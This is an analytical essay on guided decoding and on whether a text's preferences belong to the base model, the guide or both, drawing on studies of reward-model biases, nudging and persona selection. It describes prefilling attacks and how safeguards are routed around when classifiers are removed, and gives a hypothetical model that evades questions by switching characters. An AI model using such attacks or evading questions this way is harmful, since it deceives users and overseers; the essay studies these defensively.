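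The connection mostly disappeared when the models had to answer questions correctly to win money for a recipient. In a reading test with 9,427 questions, two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, and the larger gain was from 88.9% to 89.5%. Another model showed signs of doing worse for them, and two showed no clear relationship. On longer tasks that required tools, Slama and colleagues found no significant effect, although they had too few trials to detect a small one. They suggest that training for helpfulness may hide the influence of preferences, or that the rankings are learned associations with little effect on action.

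In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), Nahum, Sklar and colleagues report seemingly contrary evidence. They asked five models to rate their motivation to do various tasks from 0 to 100. Given two tasks, the models tended to choose the one they had rated higher, and their ratings correlated with the quality of their work at 0.33 to 0.41. But these correlations are across different tasks. A model may rate explaining code higher than counting to a billion because it can predict which it will do well. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the outcome.

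Nahum and colleagues also changed the prompt while keeping the task the same. Telling a model that the task was meaningless reduced its effort and the quality of its work. Promising money or threatening punishment made the models more likely to choose a task, but the motivating prompts didn't consistently improve the work. As in the other two studies, incentives influenced choices more reliably than performance.

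Models do act on some preferences. Wang and colleagues had models carry out the tasks the models chose, and found that preferences became stronger and more coherent as models became more capable, and that training objectives didn't explain many of them. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most capable models, so their result may not apply to those. None of these studies used guided decoding, but they show that a ranking can govern one kind of behaviour and have almost no effect on another. A consistent preference for praise in guided reviews would therefore be weak evidence that the system pursues praise.

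### Four tests

To locate a preference, an experimenter has to intervene in the system as well as read its texts. Two interventions are enough to distinguish the four reviewers whose outputs were identical. The table shows the results of removing the guide, and of keeping the guide but replacing the base model with one that praises films 70% of the time.

| Original base model's chance of praise | Reward difference | Original system | Guide removed | New base model |
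|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 1 | 62% | 38% | 86% |
| 62% | 0 | 62% | 62% | 70% |
| 50% | 0.51 | 62% | 50% | 80% |
| 82% | −1 | 62% | 82% | 46% |

Replacing either the base model or the guide shows which preferences come from which part. When the base model is replaced, the fair comparison is between the new system and the new base model on its own, because the guide in the first row multiplies the odds of praise by 2.7 with either base model, although the percentages differ. This test is harder to interpret with real guides, because a value function learned from one base model's completions can lose its effect on another even though the reward hasn't changed. The effect can also partly transfer. In Hwang and colleagues' experiments, a value model trained on a small Llama's runs still improved GPT-4.1-mini's scores.

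Removing one part of a guided decoding system shows whether the preference depends on that part. Setting λ to 0 removes the guide, and replacing π0 with a uniform distribution removes the base model. If the preference disappears in both cases, both parts were necessary, and the test gives no reason to attribute the preference to one rather than the other. A fine-tuned network has no guide to remove, but its developer can compare it with the network before fine-tuning.

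When contributions are measured as changes in probability, they depend on the order in which the base model and the guide are added. In the first row, starting from an even split, adding the base model first lowers the chance of praise by 12 percentage points, and adding the guide then raises it by 24. In the opposite order, the guide adds 23 points and the base model subtracts 11. Measuring in log odds removes this dependence, since the base model always contributes −0.49 and the guide +1. These figures still treat an even split as neutral, and they measure influence on the output, which even a random disturbance can have.

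The last test is whether behaviour adapts when the consequences of an action change. Suppose the experimenter writes in the prompt that the studio will withdraw any film that gets a positive review. A system whose goal is the film's success should stop praising it, while one that only favours words of praise should continue. Zhou and Ackerman's competition is a test of this kind. With a guided model, the experimenter would have to keep the guide's reward fixed, because changing it would build in the new behaviour. If the reviews adapted, repeating the test without the guide would show whether the base model could adapt on its own.

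## The case for the guide as owner of the preference

The simplest answer is that the preference belongs to the guide. The preference in the text changes when an operator changes the guide, disappears when the operator removes it, and stays when the operator replaces only the base model. We use the same reasoning when we conclude that a filter makes a lamp's light red because the light stays red with a new bulb and turns white without the filter.

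"The preference" here has to mean the difference between guided and unguided text, because base models already produce some kinds of text more often than others. The film-review model writes praise 38% of the time with no guide attached, and the guide isn't responsible for that praise.

### Moving a guide to another base model

The riskiest of the three claims is that the preference survives a change of base model. Mudgal and colleagues tested it by training prefix scorers with CD-Q for PaLM 2-XXS and attaching them, without retraining, to larger models from the same family. They attached the length scorer to PaLM 2-S and the scorer for helpful and harmless dialogue to PaLM 2-XS. In both cases the guided model did about as well as best-of-K. Their motive was practical, since a company that often replaces its base model could keep its guide but would have to repeat fine-tuning with PPO, DPO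 or IPO for each new model.

They also used the dialogue scorer to guide a version of the base model fine-tuned with DPO. With eight candidates per block (K = 8), this combination won about as often as the scorer did with K = 32 on the original model, at the same total divergence of about 5. These results fit the bound on divergence, which is 2.4 at K = 8 and 5.0 at K = 32 for a response two blocks long. DPO had already produced half the divergence from the base model, so the guide needed fewer candidates to produce the rest.

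The DPO result is weak evidence about ownership, because the DPO training and the guide used the same reward model and pushed the text in the same direction. The other two transfers are better evidence, but all the models belong to one family, and the scorers started as copies of the smallest. Hwang and colleagues' value model transferred between less similar models, since it learned from a small Llama's runs and still helped GPT-4.1-mini, though it selected whole steps of a task. Token-by-token control had barely improved the dialogues on the original base model, so the successful transfer for dialogue presumably comes from choosing between blocks.

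### Mixing rewards while the program runs

Mudgal and colleagues also changed the guide but not the base model. When the program chose blocks by the dialogue score alone, the responses became longer as well as better. A length penalty returned them to about their original length, but the win rate fell. Some of the apparent improvement therefore came with length, either because longer answers do help or because the judge, another language model, is biased toward them. An operator can adjust the balance between the dialogue score and the length penalty for each response, whereas a fine-tuned model must be retrained for each balance.

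Mixing works because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. If V₁ and V₂ are the value functions for two rewards, then the value function for a mixture of the rewards is

V(x) = a V₁(x) + b V₂(x)

where a and b are the weights the operator has chosen. Two scorers, each trained once, are enough for every mixture.

This is exact for the averages that controlled decoding uses, but it fails for the exact weights behind the tilted distribution. Suppose the operator wants answers that are both helpful and short, with a reward of 1 for each. One prefix leads equally often to a helpful long answer and an unhelpful short one. Another leads equally often to a helpful short answer and an unhelpful long one. Each reward averages 0.5 after either prefix. At λ = 2, the exact weight for the sum of the rewards is e² = 7.4 for the first prefix and (e⁴ + 1)/2 = 27.8 for the second, so tilting raises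 the second prefix's probability relative to the first's by a factor of 3.8. Multiplying the exact weights of two separate guides gives 17.6 for both prefixes, which leaves their relative probability unchanged.

The separate guides don't include how often the two rewards occur together in the base model's text. An operator who multiplies the guides gets a preference that differs from the sum of the two rewards in a way that depends on the base model.

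### One base model, many users

If the guide owns the preference, one frozen base model should be able to express the tastes of many people. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, tested this with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on nine datasets, each containing texts that users had written. Their guide is a ranker with a few million parameters. It takes three vectors from the base model's last layer, which represent the request, the user's history and the response, and predicts how closely the response matches what that user would have written. To train it, they had the base model write many candidates for each request and scored each one by its overlap with the user's own text.

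The ranker can steer a response as the base model writes it:

1. The program computes the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is low when one token dominates and high when many are about equally likely.
2. If the entropy is below a threshold, the program takes the base model's top token.
3. Otherwise, it finds the direction in which a small change to the current hidden state would raise the ranker's score fastest.
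4. It converts that direction into a bonus or penalty for every token in the vocabulary, adds this to the logits and takes the highest. The more uncertain the base model is, the more the bonus counts.

PPLM also followed a gradient, but it altered the hidden states, while this method only uses them to adjust the logits.

The base model and the ranker each keep the same weights for every user, so the differences between users must come from what each user has written. That fits the claim that changing the guide's standard changes the preference. However, the user's history is also in the base model's prompt, so the base model's probabilities change from one user to the next. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving the base model one person's history and the ranker another's, then checking whose style the text followed.

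This guide also must be retrained to work with another base model, because it was trained on one model's hidden states. It acts only where that model is uncertain, so the model's confidence determines which words the user's preferences can affect.

Steering a single response produced only part of the gain that came from having the ranker choose among many finished responses. Ma and colleagues also used the evaluation measure itself to pick the best of N responses, and the match with the user's own text kept improving as N grew. Since the base model was already writing in each user's style some of the time, they conclude that it has the ability and that the difficulty is selection. Someone who thinks the preference belongs to the guide can accept this, because a model can be able to write like someone without preferring to.

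### Taking the guide away

In token-by-token guidance, setting λ to 0 restores the base model's probabilities, so we know without an experiment that removing the guide removes what it added.

A commercial release from September 2026 looks like the same test on a much larger scale. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with different levels of safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) specifies that the two have identical weights. Fable is open to everyone, while Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Mythos remains limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic released the previous versions in the same way.

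The cybersecurity safeguards work in two stages. A probe reads the model's internal activations in every conversation and flags those that seem to concern hacking. A separate language model, trained as a classifier, then examines the flagged conversations, and the two results together determine whether to block. After a block, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over on most interfaces. Flagged biology requests go to Claude Opus 5. Fable may search source code for vulnerabilities, but requests to write exploits, carry out penetration tests or scan compiled programs go to an Opus model. Mythos relaxes some of these restrictions for people whose work requires it.

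Fable's performance on cyber tasks is nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8 when its safeguards are on. When they were removed, the same weights produced a working exploit in 245 of 250 trials on an old version of Firefox. The difference comes from the safeguards rather than the weights, though someone who saw only the outputs might conclude that Fable is reluctant to write exploits and Mythos is willing.

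But the safeguards only decide whether a conversation may continue and which model continues it. They don't change the next-token probabilities. After a switch to Opus, the text reflects Opus's dispositions rather than a blend of Fable's and the classifier's. Anthropic ran its automated behavioural audit on the complete system and found that Fable did slightly worse on several measures, because the model that took over was less well aligned. In the same audit, Mythos ran without the cyber classifiers and was slightly more willing to help with forbidden hacking.

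The case also shows preferences that the safeguards don't explain. Both versions were fine-tuned in the same way, with the aim of giving the model the values in a document Anthropic calls its constitution. In tests without the additional safeguards, Mythos still refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. Since the classifiers were absent, that reluctance must come from the weights. If we treat the safeguards as a guide, they own a narrow set of restrictions added to a model that has many dispositions of its own.

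There is little public evidence that any developer uses reward-guided decoding in a product. Mudgal and colleagues mention production only as a reason to want a guide that still works when the base model changes.

### Goals as conditions on a predictor

A more theoretical argument for the guide is that the base model has no preferences about the world. Some AI safety researchers call a system goal-agnostic if it can't be described as having unconditional preferences about anything outside itself. Their main candidate is an ideal predictor, a perfectly calibrated language model trained only to predict text. Its training penalises any prediction skewed to bring about some event.

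On this view, goals come from the conditions placed on the predictor. A prompt that opens with a villain's speech makes a villain's next words likely, and a label that marked highly rated answers in training makes good answers likely. The predictor has no goals of its own, even though the villain may. An exact classifier used at λ = 1 is also such a condition, so any goal in the guided text would have come from the guide. The researchers find this attractive because a predictor without goals has no motive to resist being switched off or to disguise its internal workings, and developers could add goals gradually and check each one.

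The argument is much stronger as a case against the base model's ownership of the preference than as a case for the guide's. A thermostat with no setting doesn't steer the room toward any temperature. Once someone sets it to 20 degrees, the thermostat and its setting together keep the room at 20, but the setting alone has no goal. By the same reasoning, the goal in a conditioned predictor belongs to the predictor and its condition together, not to the condition alone.

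The argument also doesn't cover Ma and colleagues' base model or several others in the experiments described earlier, because they had already learned to follow instructions and so were not pure predictors. And a model with no preferences about the world can still have a preference in the weaker sense of an output pattern, such as the film reviewer's base model opening with "dull" half the time.

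### What the guide learned from the base model

The case for the guide assumes that we can separate the guide from the base model. A value function makes this harder, because it depends on how a particular base model tends to finish a text.

Suppose the film guide, with its values of 0.1 for "dull", 0.5 for "fine" and 0.9 for "superb", is used with a new base model that opens with each word equally often. This model's reviews often end with praise when they begin with a complaint, and its true chances of a positive review are 0.8 after "dull", 0.5 after "fine" and 0.6 after "superb". Without a guide, 63% of its reviews are positive. With the old guide at λ = 4, it opens with "superb" 80% of the time and with "dull" only 3% of the time, and the share of positive reviews, which the guide is meant to raise, falls to 59%.

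One reply is that the reward still ranks praise above criticism, and a developer can train a new value function for the new model. On this view, the preference belongs to the reward, and the value function is only a means of satisfying it with a particular base model. I find this convincing for the ranking itself, which doesn't depend on any base model. But the text depends on the value function, which in the example steers it away from what the ranking favours.

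How much this matters in practice depends on how similar the two base models are. The PaLM 2 transfers suggest that value functions can still work when moved to another model in the same family. Measuring the true values on the new model, by having it complete many prefixes, would show whether the guide succeeded because the two models behave alike or because its errors happened to be harmless.

### Values inherited from pretraining

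A guide can also inherit values from the language model it was built from. Developers usually make a reward model by training an existing language model further, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that the starting model's values can persist in the reward model.

Researchers examined ten leading open reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and some on Meta's Llama. They gave each model 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded its score for every possible one-token answer. They then compared how the models ranked two groups of words that psychologists use. Agency words, such as "success" and "freedom", concern individual achievement, and communion words, such as "love" and "family", concern relationships. The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than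 the Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing.

The differences extended to the highest-scoring tokens, where they would affect text most. Among the top ten, the Gemma group averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama group averaged 3.67 and 2.33. In an earlier comparison of two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, one gave its top scores to versions of "Love" and the other to versions of "Freedom".

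Christian and colleagues traced the pattern back to the probabilities of the pretrained models. They also treated the difference between a Gemma model and a Llama model as an implicit reward, as though Llama were a fine-tuned Gemma. The plain log-ratio gives extreme scores to junk tokens that neither model would ever write, so they weighted it by the token's average probability:

score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

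where p is the token's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. A token that rises from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ is a hundred times as likely but scores only about 0.000002, while one that rises from 0.1 to 0.4 scores 0.35. In answer to the question about the greatest thing, "Freedom" had the highest score of all, and "Love" was second from the bottom, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairs of models they compared, and the gap generally widened as the models grew.

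Preference data can weaken the inheritance. The gap between reward models trained from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings, narrowed at first but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training on 77,000 comparisons. Roughly 100,000 comparisons from a second dataset removed most of the gap, but reward models built on Qwen still differed from both of the others after that much training. These results come mostly from one-word answers, and the controlled training used models of only 2 and 3 billion parameters, so it isn't clear how strongly the inherited values affect the choice between two long responses.

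To the objection that the preference is really the base model's, a defender of the guide can say that a preference's origin doesn't settle who owns it. People get many of their values from their parents and still hold them as their own, and a guide that favours freedom over love does so regardless of where it learned to. This is a good reply, but it means that part of the guide's ranking comes from neither the raters nor the operator, so someone who chose the guide for its preference data may not know what else it favours.

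Inheritance also weakens the swap and removal tests. If a guide and the base model it steers descend from the same language model, they may share values that remain when the guide is removed. A better experiment would train a Gemma guide and a Llama guide on the same preferences and use each to steer both a Gemma and a Llama base model. If answers about the greatest thing matched the guide's family in all four combinations, the case for the guide would be much stronger. Christian and colleagues expect the biases to show up in text, but they infer this from the reward models' scores.

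### Ranking without acting

Even if a guide's ranking is entirely its own, the guide only returns a number, and a few lines of code turn that number into a choice. If the operator sets λ to −4 instead of 4, the film guide computes the same scores, but the preference in the text reverses, and the original base model opens with "dull" 88% of the time.

Two 2022 essays by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner help explain what is missing. *Reward is not the optimization target* is about reinforcement learning, where reward adjusts a network's weights and so strengthens whatever computation led to it. Turner argues that reward shapes the network but need not become the goal it pursues, if it pursues one at all.

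For a fine-tuned model, this is a strong reason not to assign the text's preference to the reward model, which has no part in writing the text. In guided decoding, the guide's scores affect every choice, so its defender can claim that it has a more direct connection to the text than the reward model has in fine-tuning. But Turner's argument also applies to the guide, since it is a trained network. Its training reduced the error in its reward predictions. That doesn't give it a desire for accurate predictions, let alone for texts that score well.

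The other essay, *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*, warns against building an agent that searches for plans an evaluator will rate highly. Such an agent aims at high ratings rather than at what the evaluator is supposed to judge, and a powerful enough search will find the plans that least deserve their ratings. Blockwise guidance has a similar structure, because the program keeps whichever block the guide scores highest. Choosing among six or eight candidates is a weak search, but the difference between aiming at high scores and aiming at what they are meant to measure remains. A guide trained on judgements of helpfulness steers the text towards whatever it scores highly, including text it scores highly by mistake. Calling this a preference for helpfulness describes what the guide's designers intended rather than what the guide favours.

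After its base model changed, the film guide kept favouring "superb", although "dull" had become the better route to praise. A scorer can therefore reward a result without pursuing it. The guide behaved like William James's iron filings, which keep pressing against the card, rather than his Romeo, who finds another route. A developer could retrain the guide for the new model, but then the developer would have adapted, not the guide.

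## The case for the base model as owner

A guide can only score words that the base model supplies. Because guidance multiplies the base model's probabilities, it can't produce a text to which the base model gives zero probability, so the base model could have written every review that the film guide promotes. On this argument, the preference for praise was already one of the base model's dispositions, and the guide only strengthened it.

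However, the base model "could have written" any review to which it gives some probability, whether it writes such a review one time in three or almost never. The argument is therefore weaker when the guided text was less likely before guidance.

### Coverage

Coverage measures how well the base model's usual output includes the texts that a target distribution π* calls for. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, define it as

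C = the average of π*(X) / π0(X), over texts X drawn from π*

C is 1 when the target matches the base model, and it grows as the target puts more weight on texts the base model rarely writes. A large C therefore means poor coverage. Conditioning on an attribute of probability p makes every text with that attribute 1/p times as likely, so C = 1/p. For positive film reviews, C is 2.6. For safe responses, it is 1.1 if the base model is safe 90% of the time and 10,000 if it is safe 0.01% of the time.

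Guidance is inefficient when the base model rarely produces the desired kind of response. If the model gives a safe response with probability p, rejection sampling needs 1/p attempts on average to get one. An accurate token-by-token guide avoids these repeated attempts, but a value function usually learns from the base model's own responses. If p is 1 in 10,000, 10,000 of those responses would include only about one safe example.

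It also magnifies the guide's mistakes. Suppose a classifier labels 99.99% of the base model's responses correctly. If 90% of the responses are safe, the classifier can be wrong about at most 0.011% of the safe ones. If only 0.01% are safe, it can be wrong about all of them, which would make guidance useless. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm avoids this kind of problem entirely. For any algorithm and any C of at least 16 that the base model allows, there is some combination of true reward and flawed reward model for which the algorithm falls short of the target.

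### Counting the guide's contribution in bits

Information theory measures selection in bits, where one bit halves the possibilities. Conditioning on an attribute with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits. This is the minimum KL divergence derived earlier for classifiers, with logarithms to base 2.

| Attribute | Base model's chance | C | Bits from the guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe response, safe model | 90% | 1.1 | 0.15 |
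| Positive film review | 38% | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| No letter e in 32 tokens (the VGB test) | 0.06% | 1,667 | 10.7 |
| Safe response, unsafe model | 0.01% | 10,000 | 13.3 |

Even 13.3 bits is little compared with the rest of the information that determines a text. Picking one 200-token response from all those possible with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 3,322 bits. If the base model gives that response a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰⁰, or two bits per token, it supplies 2,922 of those bits. The guide adds 13.3, and random sampling supplies the remaining 386.7. By this count, the base model contributes about 220 times as much as the guide.

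The bit count doesn't measure how much each bit matters. A single bit can decide whether the answer is "yes" or "no", even if hundreds more go into phrasing it. Most of the base model's 2,922 bits go into producing grammatical, relevant English. This base model is 9,999 times as likely to produce an unsafe response as a safe one, and the guide's 13.3 bits overturn that.

Bits also don't measure the skill a selection requires. Picking the one correct proof out of 1,024 equally likely attempts takes 10 bits, whether the guide checked every step or made a lucky guess.

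An average safety rate can also understate how much the guide contributes. Suppose a base model is always safe on nine prompts out of ten, but safe only 0.01% of the time on the tenth. It is safe 90% of the time overall. The guide supplies an average of 1.33 bits per prompt, all on the tenth, rather than the 0.15 bits that the overall rate would suggest. A base model can therefore be the main source of safe behaviour in ordinary conversations and contribute almost nothing to it under attack.

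### How few words need changing

Some experiments suggest that changing a few words is enough to change a model's behaviour. In 2023, Lin and colleagues compared Llama 2 models before and after they were tuned as assistants, and found that tuning substantially changed the probabilities at only a small share of positions, mostly for stylistic words. In *Nudging* (2024), Fei, Razeghi and Singh looked for a way to predict those positions. They had a tuned model answer questions, then checked how highly the untuned version ranked each token the tuned model chose. They counted a position as affected by tuning if the token ranked fourth or lower.

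The untuned model was usually uncertain at these positions. For Llama 2 on arithmetic problems, its top token had a probability below 0.5 at only 11% of all positions, but those positions included more than 80% of the affected ones.

Nudging uses this pattern. A large untuned model writes until the probability of its top token falls below a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4. A small tuned model then supplies one word, and the large model continues. In one example, the problem is to find how many students didn't make a basketball team when 43 tried out and 26 were called back. On its own, the large Llama 2 immediately gave the wrong answer, 21. When the small model supplied "Sure, I'd" and later "So, let's", the large model worked through the problem and reached the correct answer, 17.

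The table shows average scores on 11 tests of mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge.

| Family (large and small model) | Large, untuned | Small, tuned | Large, tuned | Nudging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B and 7B) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 56.7 | 57.9 |
| Gemma 2 (27B and 2B) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 74.4 | 70.3 |
| OLMo (7B and 1B) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 39.2 | 40.8 |

The small model usually supplied about 10% of the tokens. For Gemma 2, Fei and colleagues report that 5% was enough to recover 93% of the large tuned model's performance. That figure overstates nudging's contribution, because the small tuned model reaches 75% by itself. Nudging closes 78% of the gap between the two tuned models, which is still impressive for so few tokens.

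Most of the ability comes from the large model. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 solved 25.5% of the arithmetic problems in GSM8K on its own, but the words it supplied raised the large Gemma 2's score from 6.7% to 65.3%. Scores improved considerably when a bigger model wrote the rest of the text, while a bigger model for supplying the words made little difference.

But these results mostly show what the base model can do, not what it prefers, because Fei and colleagues use "alignment" mainly to mean following instructions, and most of their tests have right answers. Their safety test is more relevant to ownership. A small safe model made a large unsafe one much safer, which suggests that the large model could already produce safe answers but needed the small model's words to do so.

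Inserting a small share of the words can also involve a lot of selection. With a threshold of 0.3, every inserted word begins with a token that the base model would have sampled less than 30% of the time, so each word adds at least 1.7 bits of selection. Ten such words add at least 17 bits, which is more than enough to turn the model that is safe 0.01% of the time into a safe one. The program also inserts the word however unlikely the base model was to produce it, so the argument that a guide only reweights the base model's options doesn't strictly apply to nudging.

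The same is true of a method from June 2026 that needs no tuned model to supply the words. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) uses entropy to find the positions where the base model is uncertain. At each one, the program computes which token would raise a reward model's score fastest and inserts it. The base model then writes up to the next uncertain position. The program repeats this a few times for each segment and keeps the version with the highest reward.

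Lin and Zhang tested the method against prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the first words of a harmful answer and has the model continue. The attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time against an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Best-of-64 lowered the rate to 34.3%, and the new method lowered it to 26.2%. On a 3-billion-parameter model with a weaker reward model, the rate fell only from 67.8% to 59.4%.

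They also varied the entropy threshold on 100 harmful prompts:

| Inserted tokens | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| 16.2% | 25% |
| 9.7% | 26% |
| 6.3% | 38% |
| 3.1% | 38% |

Inserting more than about one token in ten hardly helped, which supports the idea that a few positions matter most. But when the program inserted no tokens and chose only among segments the base model had proposed, attacks succeeded 38% of the time instead of 26%. Lin and Zhang argue that search can't recover good responses the base model rarely writes, and that the inserted tokens improve its coverage. If so, part of the safety came from words the base model was unlikely to offer. Their base models had also learned to follow instructions, so the refusals that the inserted words brought out may come from that earlier tuning.

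### How steered words carry over

A few words can have a large effect because they become part of the prefix, and nothing in the prefix marks which words came from a guide. In the film example, if the program forces the first word to be "superb" and the base model writes everything after it without guidance, the share of positive reviews rises from 38% to 90%.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, 2026) offers an explanation of this carry-over. In this account, a network learns to predict text during pre-training, which requires it to model the people and fictional characters who appear in that text. Post-training, the later stage that produces a chatbot, then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. On this view, the network treats the words of a reply as evidence about who is speaking. A reply that begins "Sure, here's" probably comes from someone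 who is complying, so the network is likely to continue it that way. That would explain why prefilling attacks work, and why an inserted word can also turn a reply back towards refusal.

Researchers asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants and wrote the start of its private reasoning, a remark about not revealing "my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", a standard goal for dangerous AI in stories about machines taking over. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that post-training taught Claude this goal. The opening words required some secret goal, and the network filled in one that suited the character.

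This is good evidence for the base model's contribution. The opening didn't mention paperclips, just as a guide that favours a polite greeting doesn't specify what a polite character would refuse to do. The rest of the character depends on what the base model has learned about such characters.

### What the model has before post-training

Several base models in the guidance experiments were already chatbots and may have preferences from their post-training. The better test is whether a model with only pretraining has preferences.

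*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* looked for preferences in a network's internal numbers. The researchers had Gemma 3, a chatbot with 27 billion parameters, choose between pairs of tasks, and fitted a score for each task to its choices. They then trained a probe, a weighted sum of the internal numbers, which predicted the scores of new tasks with a correlation of 0.87. The probe's weights define a direction in which the numbers can be shifted. The researchers could change the chance that Gemma chose the first task from about 1% to about 99% by shifting the numbers for one task along this direction and those for the other task the opposite way.

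The direction tracked whichever character the model was playing. It normally scored harmless tasks above harmful ones, but the order reversed when the prompt described a sadist and the response had already begun to carry out the task. The researchers also trained each probe on one character and tested it on others. Each probe's errors leaned towards the character it was trained on, and the default Assistant held no special position. The errors should have leaned towards a common ranking if the network had one fixed preference beneath all its characters. The characters do seem to share some machinery, since a probe trained on one partly predicted the preferences of the rest.

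These findings have limits. Pushing along the direction barely affected the choices of a larger Qwen model, and deleting the direction from Gemma changed only about 2% of its choices. Both models had been through post-training, so the paper doesn't show that a pretrained model has such preferences.

An earlier report on the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, did examine a pretrained Gemma. On topics left out of the training data, a probe reading the pretrained model's internal numbers predicted task scores with a correlation of 0.63. The figure was 0.82 for the chatbot and 0.35 for a small text encoder, which represents only what the task is about. The pretrained model therefore contains information related to the chatbot's preferences, but the scores came from the chatbot's choices, not the pretrained model's. The report suggests that the pretrained model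 may represent either what the character it is playing values or complicated facts about the tasks that happen to correlate with the chatbot's preferences. The small encoder is a weak comparison, so some of the gap between 0.35 and 0.63 may come from the larger model's better understanding of the tasks.

Marks and colleagues describe a more direct test. A user promises to flip a coin to choose between two tasks, and the text stops just before the result. One task is among those Claude Sonnet 4.5 most prefers, such as a calculation about dice, and the other is among those it least prefers, such as planning to poison a city's water. With this pair, Claude gave an 88% probability to the outcome leading to the dice problem and 1% to the other. Across 50 versions of the test, it consistently gave a higher probability to the outcome leading to the task it preferred, while the pretrained model behind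 it typically gave each outcome about 50%.

This test shows that the chatbot's preference had spread beyond the Assistant's lines, and that the pretrained model had no comparable bias. But the pretrained model was writing the user's words, so the result doesn't rule out preferences in the characters it can play. Together, the two experiments suggest that pre-training supplies much of the information needed to rank the tasks, and that post-training makes the ranking affect what the model writes.

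### From possible to preferred

If the claim that the preference was "already there" means only that the base model could have produced the text, it doesn't show that the model had that preference. Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so the model could produce any safe response. A program that picks tokens uniformly at random could too, and nobody would say that it prefers safety.

A defender of the base model can answer that ownership is a matter of degree and depends on coverage. The guide mostly removes exceptions if the model is already safe 90% of the time, but it reverses the model's usual behavior if the model is safe only 0.01% of the time. On this answer, the argument for the base model as owner holds only in the first case. Ownership can also change from one prompt to the next, as it would for the model that is unsafe on one prompt in ten.

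Even good coverage shows only what a model can write, which may differ from what it prefers to write. A translator who can render insults fluently needn't like insulting people, and a model that writes polite and rude replies equally often can do both without favouring either. If a preference is just a pattern in the outputs, the model that is safe 90% of the time does prefer safe responses. But if having a preference means pursuing a goal, frequency isn't enough to establish one in either model. In that case, a few nudges can show at most that the base model is disposed to write as a helpful assistant when the text so far calls for one.

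The base model has many other conditional dispositions. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued with metadata from a programming notebook. Given other openings, the same kind of network can write as a sadist or a machine obsessed with paperclips. If a model owned every preference it could express, the base model would own the preferences of all these characters, including contradictory ones.

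Marks and colleagues describe two opposite views of the network that produces the characters, and are unsure which is closer to the truth. In one view, the network is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes. In the other, it is like an operating system that runs the characters and wants nothing itself, which fits the claim that a pure predictor has no goals. If the operating-system view is right, the preferences in a guided text belong to a character, and the base model is a poor candidate for their owner.

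The base model still has a good claim to the preferences that come along with a character. Suppose a guide scores only politeness, but the resulting polite character also avoids taking sides in politics. An experimenter could test where such unscored traits come from by attaching the same guide to two base models. If the traits differed between the models, and also differed when each model wrote equally polite text without the guide, they would belong to the base models. This claim is narrower than saying that the base model owns the preference for politeness, but the paperclip example makes it plausible.

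Some patterns in the text may not belong to any character. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Post-training rewards the network for answering questions well but denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when someone asks about those Games. Neither character lies, because Bob doesn't know the answer and Alice is never asked. A guide could produce the same evasion from outside the network by making Bob's words more likely whenever the Olympics came up.

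## The case for the combined system as owner

A guided system's top-ranked token can differ from both the base model's and the guide's. Suppose the next token must be A, B or C, and the guidance strength is 1.

| Next token | Base probability | Guide's weight | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

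Under greedy decoding, the base model alone writes A, a program that followed only the guide would write C, and the two together write B. B ranks first at any λ between about 0.16 and 6.2, so the result doesn't depend on precise tuning. Since neither part puts B first, the preference for B seems to belong to the combination.

The example is weaker than it looks, because B is a compromise that both parts rank second. Multiplication can produce such a compromise at a single token, but it can't reverse a ranking on which the base model and the guide agree, because a token that both score higher also has the larger product.

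### What the combination maximises

The compromise is the best solution to an objective that includes both parts. Korbak and colleagues fold the KL penalty into the reward, and separating the two logarithms inside that penalty gives

J(π) = average of [ r(X) + β log π0(X) ] + β × entropy of π

where the average is over texts drawn from π, and the entropy is that of whole texts rather than single tokens.

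This objective adds the base model's log-probability, weighted by β, to the guide's reward, which doesn't itself depend on how likely the base model is to write a text. A text that is half as probable under the base model therefore needs 0.69β more reward to get the same combined score.

With β = 1 and the logarithm of the guide's weight as the reward, the combined scores are −3.00 for A, −1.83 for B and −3.00 for C. Always choosing B would give the highest average score. The optimal policy chooses B only 62% of the time, which lowers the average to −2.28 but adds 0.93 in entropy.

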